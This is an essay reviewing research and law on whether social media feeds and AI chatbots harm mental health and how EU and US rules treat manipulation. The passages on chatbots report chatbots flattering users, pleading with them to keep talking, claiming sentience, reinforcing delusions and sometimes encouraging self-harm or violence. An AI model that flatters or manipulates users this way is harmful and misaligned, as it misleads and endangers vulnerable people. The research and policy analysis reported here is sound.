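Randomised trials suggest that people feel slightly better, on average, when they stop using Facebook for several weeks. Researchers have collected cases of delusions and suicide among chatbot users, but they usually cannot tell whether the chatbot caused them. Very little of this research tests manipulation. Most of it compares people who use a whole service with people who don't, or examines what chatbots wrote to people who later reported harm.

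### Facebook's experiment on its users' moods

In 2014, Facebook published a test of how its product affected people's feelings, which companies seldom do. The test covered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Facebook's software left out some posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for another. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

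People who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words per 10,000 words they wrote, and people who saw fewer negative posts used about 7 fewer negative words per 10,000. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, and the researchers could detect them only because each group included about 155,000 people who posted that week.

The experiment is good evidence that a feed's selection of posts can change what people do, because nothing else differed between the groups. But it is poor evidence of harm, because people may match the tone of the posts around them without feeling any different, and nobody asked the users how they felt. Kramer and his colleagues doubted that users were simply imitating what they saw, because those who saw fewer negative posts also wrote slightly more positive words, but people imitating a more cheerful feed would do that too.

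The experiment became notorious for the way Facebook ran it. According to Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. Cornell's review board had decided that its rules didn't cover the project because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish because the federal rules on consent did not bind a private company, but he was concerned that users might not have been able to consent or opt out. The test itself is suspect on the hidden influence account, because users could not easily have discovered that Facebook was choosing posts to see whether their emotions would change.

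### Facebook before the feed

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied an earlier version of Facebook. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other American colleges at different times, and opened to the general public in September 2006. The researchers combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national student health survey. This let them compare how students' mental health changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how it changed at colleges that had not.

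Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effects were largest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics put them most at risk of mental illness, and more of them were diagnosed with depression or took antidepressants.

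The most likely explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with other students. The effects were larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families, or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking.

This design avoids some problems of studies that pay volunteers to log off. It measures the effect of a whole community adopting a service, and the students were not reporting their mood to researchers who had asked them to change their habits. Like any staggered-rollout comparison, it assumes that colleges with and without Facebook would otherwise have followed similar trends. Braghieri and colleagues tested this assumption in several ways, including by comparing students at the same college who had used Facebook for different lengths of time.

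This version of Facebook, however, had no news feed, so ranking software cannot have caused the harm. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that it also lacked general photo sharing. A feed might make comparisons with other people more frequent or more painful, but the college study cannot show this. The study does suggest that some of the harm in later studies could come from seeing other people's lives, regardless of how a company orders the posts.

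### Paying people to log off

In the best-known early deactivation trial, published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left reported an improvement in well-being of about 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a similar trial with a sample about 20 times as large, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025).

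The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of each sample \$150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and offered the rest \$25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Asking both groups to log off made it less likely that their answers would differ just because one group had been asked to. At the end, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

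| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Significant on its own? | Yes | Yes (*p* = 0.016) |
| Significant after allowing for the trial's many other outcomes? | Yes | No (*p* = 0.14) |
| Group with the largest apparent benefit | People over 35 | Women under 25 |

Leaving Facebook has a real but very small effect on emotional state. If emotional state follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who left for six weeks would feel better than a randomly chosen person who returned after one week about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if leaving made no difference. Allcott and colleagues note that the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. The results for age groups are less certain because the researchers had not planned those comparisons.

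The average could still hide a larger harm to a few people. The trial also tested leaving a single platform rather than all social media. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. Someone who replaces Instagram with TikTok is still using a recommender system.

Like any deactivation trial, this one cannot separate the effect of ranking from that of the rest of the service. The benefit was no larger for people who were more involved in politics, which is some evidence against political content as the cause.

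Allcott and colleagues also had ordinary survey data on the same people, so they could check what a non-experimental study would have found. The usual methods gave answers that differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions. This is a serious problem for the wider literature, which consists largely of non-experimental studies, including 226 in one meta-analysis they cite.

Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both services. The academics took no payment and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. The trial was also limited to people willing to leave for the sums on offer, so it excluded anyone who wanted more than \$25 a week to give up Instagram.

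### Is there any benefit from cutting down?

In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and mental health. The average effect was 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and he concluded that the experiments do not show that social media use causes poor mental health. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed studies of very short breaks from social media with studies of longer ones. If heavy users feel restless in their first days away, a brief experiment may measure withdrawal and miss a later improvement.

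The two sides' estimates of the effect are closer than their conclusions suggest. Ferguson's average is slightly larger than the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, and almost identical to the 0.085 from the college study. His analysis combined mostly small experiments and could not rule out an effect of zero, whereas a trial with nearly 20,000 people could. His finding of "no significant effect" is therefore compatible with a small benefit from logging off.

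Researchers still disagree about whether such a small effect matters. Allcott and colleagues report that an index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The Facebook effect they measured is about a sixth of that, although the two indexes differ. Braghieri and colleagues argue that trials could miss part of the harm because they last only weeks and each participant leaves while their friends stay. A teenager who logs off alone may miss invitations, which would not happen if the whole school logged off. But trials could also exaggerate the benefit of leaving, for example if the payment itself cheers people up.

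### Changing the ranking

Experiments that change the order of posts come closer to isolating the algorithm's effect, because people still have the service and their friends on it. In an audit published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed Twitter users posts from their own ranked timelines and posts they would have seen in a chronological one. The ranking, which favoured posts likely to get clicks and replies, showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological timeline did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

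This is direct evidence of what a ranking system selects, which is very hard to get from screenshots. It also fits Klenk's description of indifference, since the software promoted posts that held people's attention whether or not people valued them. But Milli and colleagues asked for reactions to individual posts, so they could not determine how months of using such a feed affect mental health.

In a 2025 study by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. For some people, the extension moved down posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules, and for others it moved them up. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer of the hostile posts also reported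 less anger and sadness while using the feed.

Piccardi's design resembles a trial that removes one suspected cause of harm, and it did not need the company's permission. However, the suspected cause was a type of post rather than a manipulative technique, and a sincere user's furious post may upset people without anyone trying to manipulate them. Less anger during a ten-day experiment also does not show that depression would fall.

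Experiments that only remove an algorithm may miss its lasting effects. In a study of X's feed published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on made some political opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse the change. One explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. If a feed harmed someone's mental health in the same way, turning off the ranking might bring no improvement, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the algorithm had done no harm.

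### Loneliness and dependence on chatbots

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest randomised trial of chatbot use and loneliness, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

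Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, report that the conditions assigned in Fang and colleagues' randomised trial had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes and were more dependent on it. The trial randomised the voice and the topics but let participants decide how long to talk, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. It therefore does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, though news reports can easily present it that way. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also could not show whether using one is worse than using none.

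Some evidence suggests that distress comes before dependence on chatbots. Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Two surveys are too few to establish which comes first, and they would not detect a harm that takes years to develop.

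Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how long they use it. According to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*, researchers who studied volunteers' companion chats found no general link between intensive use and poor well-being. Well-being was lower among people who wanted companionship and had few friends offline. Companion chatbots may fail the people who most need company, or isolated people may simply be unhappy already and turn to chatbots for company.

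Dependence is also hard to measure. Of the 36 articles on it that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 19 reported correlations from a single point in time, and many used questionnaires adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction. One survey classed 76% of 1,000 users as mildly to moderately dependent, a share so high that its questionnaire was probably measuring something much more ordinary than addiction.

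People can become so attached to a companion app that its closure hurts them, even if it never sent manipulative messages such as pleas to stay. When the app Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks and others interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

### What flattery does

Research on flattery comes closer to testing a manipulative technique. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments in which 1,604 people read or received advice about a conflict with another person. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not.

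The flattered participants became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore keep the flattery, much as OpenAI did before it withdrew its flattering update in 2025.

Both groups used a chatbot and only the suspect feature differed, a control that most trials of feeds lack. On the mistake account, the flattery was manipulative if it left people with an inflated view of their own case. The harm could also fall on someone outside the conversation, such as a sister who never gets an apology. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites the findings to support a warning that chatbots may cause a public health crisis. This warning goes well beyond the experiments,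 which measured opinions and intentions shortly after the advice but not whether friendships ended or anyone became depressed.

Flattery could in theory do much more when it is repeated. Kartik Chandra and others have simulated a perfectly rational user who talks to a flattering chatbot, and found that even this user can become confident in a delusion. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose a woman gives her new theory of physics a 10% chance of being right. She assumes that the chatbot would praise 80% of correct theories and 20% of wrong ones, so each time it praises hers, she multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4:

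| Times the chatbot has praised the theory | Her odds that it is right | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

If the chatbot praises every theory, its praise is not evidence, and her confidence should still be at 10%. She overestimated how candid the chatbot is and wrongly assumed that asking it again would give her new evidence. The rest of her reasoning is correct, so like Othello, she is misled through her ability to draw conclusions. The calculation shows that such a spiral is possible but not that it is common, and most people would ask somebody else before they reached 88%.

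### Chats by people with delusions

The most detailed evidence on real delusional spirals comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the model was known, it was mostly the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT. Many of the participants came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories.

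The researchers listed 28 kinds of message and used a language model to find them. The model marked 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of replies and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Some form of flattery or excessive agreement appeared in more than 70% of replies according to one passage of the paper, and in more than 80% according to another.

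The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. The researchers checked by hand and found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives both 17% and 33% as the share in which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts.

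After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to express romantic interest. The experiment on companion apps' farewells is better evidence that a message can prolong a chat, because it assigned the replies at random.

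The logs show that chatbots sent dangerous messages to vulnerable people. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so they couldn't measure how often this happens. They also had no diagnoses or comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the messages made anyone ill. If chatbots flatter healthy users just as much, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people became deluded. Moore told a journalist only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

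Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to ask who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. The share left after *k* turns is

*e*^(−λ*k*)

where λ is the rate of fading. They estimated λ separately for each direction of influence.

| Direction of influence | λ | Share left after one turn |
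|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 1.51 | 22% |
| Chatbot on user | 0.86 | 42% |
| User on the user's own later messages | 0.29 | 75% |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 0.27 | 76% |

At first, users influenced the chatbot far more than it influenced them, but after about two turns the chatbot had the greater influence. A model that left out the chatbot's influence on users fitted the data much worse. This suggests that users introduce a delusional idea and chatbots keep it going, largely by staying consistent with what they have already written.

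Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern in time is necessary for causation but not sufficient. A sleepless night could make someone's messages more delusional for hours while the chatbot's replies merely reflected them. The labels are also a weakness, because human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time when the software flagged a user's message as delusional. The software also read the three preceding messages for context, so a strange reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look delusional too, creating some apparent influence where there was none.

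Researchers could not ethically run a controlled experiment to test whether chatbots that encourage delusions harm people. They also have no obvious safe alternative to compare such a chatbot with, because simply contradicting a delusion often fails to help.

### Severe cases and how common they are

Psychiatrists have begun to search medical records for cases of harm linked to chatbots. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of thousands of patients and found cases in which chatbots had apparently reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. Moore and colleagues put the number of these patients at 38. The rate of harm cannot be calculated from these figures, because psychiatrists do not routinely ask about chatbots and may have missed many cases, and some of the 38 patients might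 have deteriorated anyway.

News reports are an even less reliable guide to how often harm occurs. Chung et al. (2026) analysed the coverage, and Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, by the same team, counts 71 articles about 36 cases. Suicides of young people featured prominently. Their prominence reflects what editors consider newsworthy at least as much as what chatbots do, since a middle-aged man who slowly withdraws from his friends will seldom make the news. Chung et al. state that such reports cannot establish causality.

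*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* notes that the timing also varied widely across the 36 cases, with trouble beginning anywhere from less than 48 hours to months after the person started using the chatbot. A breakdown within two days is more likely to have been under way already, although the chatbot could still have made it worse. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* cites a person whose first psychosis followed immersive chatbot use. This person had no earlier diagnosis of psychosis, but the timing could still be a coincidence.

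A paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. It also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness. The paper draws on existing research, so treating it as further proof alongside the cases and surveys it discusses would count the same evidence twice. In an October 2026 news story about the paper, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms", which is a stronger claim than that the two are linked.

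The largest published figure is an estimate by OpenAI, reported by Diel and colleagues, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. OpenAI made the estimate with its own software. Many people in crisis may therefore be talking to a chatbot, which is a good reason to make the replies safe, but the estimate does not show how many would be in crisis without ChatGPT.

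Diel and colleagues found 119 articles on chatbots and mental health harms, and the evidence was weakest for the most alarming harms. Of the seven articles on psychosis, six were conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on invented conversations and found that the chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when users only hinted at them. There was better evidence, from experiments, that people who hand a mental task to a chatbot then do worse at similar tasks on their own. The science on minors' use of chatbots is limited, according to a Virginia state report, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

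### Evidence that chatbots help

Diel and colleagues excluded articles about benefits, so the length of their list of harms does not show whether chatbots do more harm than good. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues describe, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built for therapy. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. People on a waiting list receive no attention and know it, so the comparison probably overstates the chatbot's benefit somewhat. The trial is still stronger evidence than exists for most of the harms, because people were assigned to the treatment at random.

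Other evidence of benefit has the same weaknesses as the evidence of harm. The University of Sussex's *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* describes users of the app Wysa who said it helped them, particularly if they had formed a bond with it, but people who disliked the app had probably stopped using it. *Tool or Companion?* cites surveys in several countries that link attachment to chatbots with feeling supported and less lonely, whereas some of the studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed link social use with more loneliness. These associations don't show whether the chatbots caused either outcome.

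Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports research in which AI companions improved users' mental health but may have harmed their relationships with other people. The same person could experience both effects. Both were stronger when the companion appeared through augmented reality.

### The studies compared

In the table, SD stands for standard deviations. The rows do not form a ranking, because a small effect on an average user and a severe event in a few people are not on the same scale.

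| Study | What it compared | Kind of harm | Size of effect | Did it test manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Feeds with fewer positive or negative posts against feeds with random gaps | Gloomier wording in users' own posts | 0.02 SD | No, though users did not know of the change |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges before and after Facebook arrived | Poor mental health | 0.085 SD | No; there was no feed |
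| Allcott and colleagues' 2020 trial | Four weeks without Facebook against normal use | Lower well-being | About 0.09 SD | No |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks away against one | Unhappiness, depression and anxiety | 0.060 SD (Facebook), 0.041 SD (Instagram) | No |
| Ferguson | 27 experiments combined | Poor mental health | 0.088 SD, not significant | No |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked against chronological posts | Worse feelings about political opponents | More angry and hostile posts in the ranked feed | No, but it showed what the ranking promotes |
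| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down | Hostility, anger and sadness | About 2 points out of 100 for hostility | Only a type of content |
| Fang and colleagues | Voices and topics of a chatbot | Loneliness and dependence | No significant effect of the assigned conditions | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering against non-flattering advice | Overconfidence, less willingness to make up | Significant shifts in opinions and intentions | Yes, if flattery counts as manipulation |
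| Moore and colleagues | Nothing; 19 people's chat logs | Delusions, suicidal and violent thoughts | Cannot be estimated | No, but it counted flattery and claims of sentience |
| Mehta and colleagues | Earlier and later messages in the same people's logs | Delusional messages | The chatbot's influence outlasted the user's | No |
| Therapy chatbot trial | Chatbot against waiting list | None: symptoms improved | Significant benefit | No |

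## What must be proved before manipulation is forbidden?

A rule against manipulation can require proof of a forbidden technique, an intention to manipulate, an effect on people's choices, or harm. Each extra requirement makes the rule harder to enforce. A companion app that sends pleading messages to users who say goodbye is a good test case, because researchers have shown that these messages keep people talking but have not shown that they make people ill.

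### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, and point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines explaining each element in February 2025, but *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says they are not binding.

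The Act does not define a manipulative technique, but the guidelines describe it as one that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Unlike the hidden influence account, the guidelines cover influence that people notice but cannot resist. They also cover techniques that no human intended, such as those a chatbot learns because human feedback rewarded them in training. However, a developer who took suitable precautions has not broken the ban if the manipulative behaviour is incidental.

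The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. Under point (a), this means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Regulators need not show that anyone's behaviour has already changed. They normally ask how the technique would affect the average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. That exception matters because software may select a message for the few people who cannot resist it. Point (b) does not mention informed decisions, since the Commission assumes that vulnerable people are already less able to make them.

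The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A humanlike, engaging app is allowed if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A plausible causal link must connect the technique to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. A developer is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of personal events the developer could not have foreseen.

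The harm requirement also keeps cases like Tonya's, in which manipulation helps its target, outside the Act's ban. Under the guidelines, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking is not banned, because the long-term health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them could still object to the chatbot on moral grounds.

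Small losses to many people are also hard to fit into the Act. Suppose a chatbot tricks 10 million people into paying €8 each for a month of a service they do not want. The company takes €80 million, but the guidelines require a significant effect on each individual, and €8 is probably not one. The guidelines also say that point (b) does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. A regulator would therefore have to use point (a) against an app that exploits lonely adults.

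In 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both took effect on 2 December. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) does not mention significant harm. A developer breaks the new rules if such output is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not installed adequate safeguards. Such material is much easier to recognise than manipulation, so lawmakers had less need for a harm requirement to keep the bans narrow.

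### Is the AI Act's threshold too high?

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a June 2023 draft of the Act for leaving key terms undefined and considering only behaviour. An AI system could change what people do much later by changing what they like today. For example, a feed might gradually give someone a taste for extreme dieting videos without affecting any decision that an investigator could identify at the time. Franklin and colleagues therefore wanted the Act to forbid manipulating preferences as well.

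The guidelines address part of this criticism. Their definition of subliminal techniques is close to the broad one Franklin and colleagues recommended, which includes messages people can see but whose effects they do not understand. They also cover interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. But the final Act still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Its list of vulnerabilities is also shorter than the draft's, which included known or predicted personality traits.

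Franklin and colleagues propose defining an informed decision partly as one made without manipulation. But the Act uses impaired decisions to identify the manipulation it forbids, so a court that adopted this definition would be reasoning in a circle.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about chatbots that worsen someone's mental health over months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations. He accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent this kind. He also thinks that telling users they are talking to an AI is not enough, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine. Some evidence suggests that this disclosure increases trust.

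The guidelines recognise that psychological harm can build up slowly, and they let regulators act before it occurs, but evidence is still hard to obtain. Even with the chat logs of 19 people, Moore and colleagues could not establish that chatbots had made anyone ill. Regulators need only a plausible link, not scientific proof, but a developer can nearly always point to something else in the user's life as a possible cause.

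There are good reasons to keep the threshold high. The Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Philosophers disagree about whether guilt-tripping someone and wearing a good suit both count as manipulation, so fining a company 7% of its turnover for crossing such an uncertain line would be unfair. A ban can also deprive people of a product that helps them. Without a harm requirement, a hostile regulator might use the ban against a chatbot that argued persuasively for an unpopular opinion.

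These reasons support reserving the heaviest penalties for serious harm, but they do not show that the law should ignore lesser manipulation. According to the guidelines, EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm.

### Deceptive design without proof of injury

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission does not have to prove that anyone was harmed to find a breach. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned the site's blue checkmark. Anyone could buy the mark, so it misled users about whether X had verified an account.

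However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. An ordinary online shop with a fake countdown timer would therefore come under consumer law instead.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial, so American law handles the €8 charge better than the AI Act does. But under long-standing FTC policy, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice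 unfair.

The Amazon Prime case also involved a more specific law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel. Shortly before the September 2025 settlement, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The settlement ended the case before a jury could decide the other allegations.

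Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds. Customers qualified for an automatic refund if they had joined through certain screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Low use is only a rough sign that someone never wanted Prime, but it is far easier to check than a customer's state of mind.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

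On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend the ban on manipulative design to every trader with an online interface. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. Article 10 would forbid interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Act would also blacklist some designs as unfair in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to show that these designs had any effect on choice. The Commission could extend this blacklist, and could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

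*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A companion app that kept people talking by pleading with them could then be distorting an economic decision, even if the app was free. Under the proposal, personal circumstances can also make someone vulnerable. A recently bereaved adult might qualify if grief had seriously impaired their judgment, but point (b) of the AI Act would probably not cover them.

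Article 12 is the most relevant provision for the 14-year-old who sees a skin-cream advert after posting that she feels ugly. It would forbid adverts based on profiling if the trader knew with reasonable certainty that she was a minor, so she would not have to show that the advert hurt her. Adults would get less protection. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but Article 12 does not include it.

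Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would also let people turn off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves users with too much responsibility. Research on defaults supports this concern, because many people never change a preset option. If addictive features are on by default, the people who most need to turn them off may be the least likely to do so.

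### Causation in American courts

People who sue for a psychological injury have to prove the injury and its cause. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. TikTok and Snap, which she also sued, settled before the trial, so the jury did not decide whether their products harmed her.

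California law required her to show that the companies' conduct was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in her injury, meaning that it contributed in more than a trivial way. She did not have to prove that social media was the only cause of her problems, or even the main one. The judge told the jurors not to consider the content of the posts she had seen, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

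In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, so the verdict may not stand. The verdict concerns one person's injury, and it does not conflict with trials that find small average effects, because a product can seriously harm one user and barely affect most others. The jury also did not have to decide whether the design was manipulative, because a company can be liable for carelessly designing an addictive product even if it tricks nobody.

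Two prominent chatbot cases show how little an allegation or a settlement can establish. Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, but at that stage judges assume the alleged facts are true. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, which left causation undecided. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

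The table compares what someone enforcing each rule has to show.

| Rule | Technique or conduct | Effect on choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Aim or effect of impairing an informed decision | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Aim or effect of distorting behaviour | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely |
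| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Platform design that deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs choice | Part of the definition | None |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | The same kinds of design by any trader | Likely effect; none for blacklisted designs | None |
| US law on deception | Misleading claim, omission or practice | Likely to matter to a reasonable consumer's decision | None |
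| US law on unfairness | Any commercial practice | Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury | Substantial, usually financial |
| California negligence law | Careless conduct | None | Actual injury, with the conduct a substantial factor |

None of these rules requires intent to manipulate, at least as the Commission reads the AI Act. A company therefore cannot avoid them just by letting an automated test choose its designs.

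### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Sunstein argues on both Kantian and welfarist grounds that people have a moral right not to be manipulated by governments or companies. He is more cautious about a general legal right, because a vague ban might cover flirting or ordinary salesmanship. He thinks the law should instead begin with particular practices, such as charging people under terms they never actively accepted. He compares the worst of these practices to theft, because a manipulator who tricks someone out of money takes it without real consent.

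Treating manipulation like theft suits subscription traps very well. Customers have grounds for complaint as soon as they lose money, whether or not they are distressed, and companies can know exactly what to avoid. The approach could extend to lost time, though courts would find an hour of unwanted scrolling harder to value than an unwanted charge. It works less well for a chatbot that flatters someone into abandoning a friendship, because the company has not taken the friendship for itself.

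### What AI companies forbid

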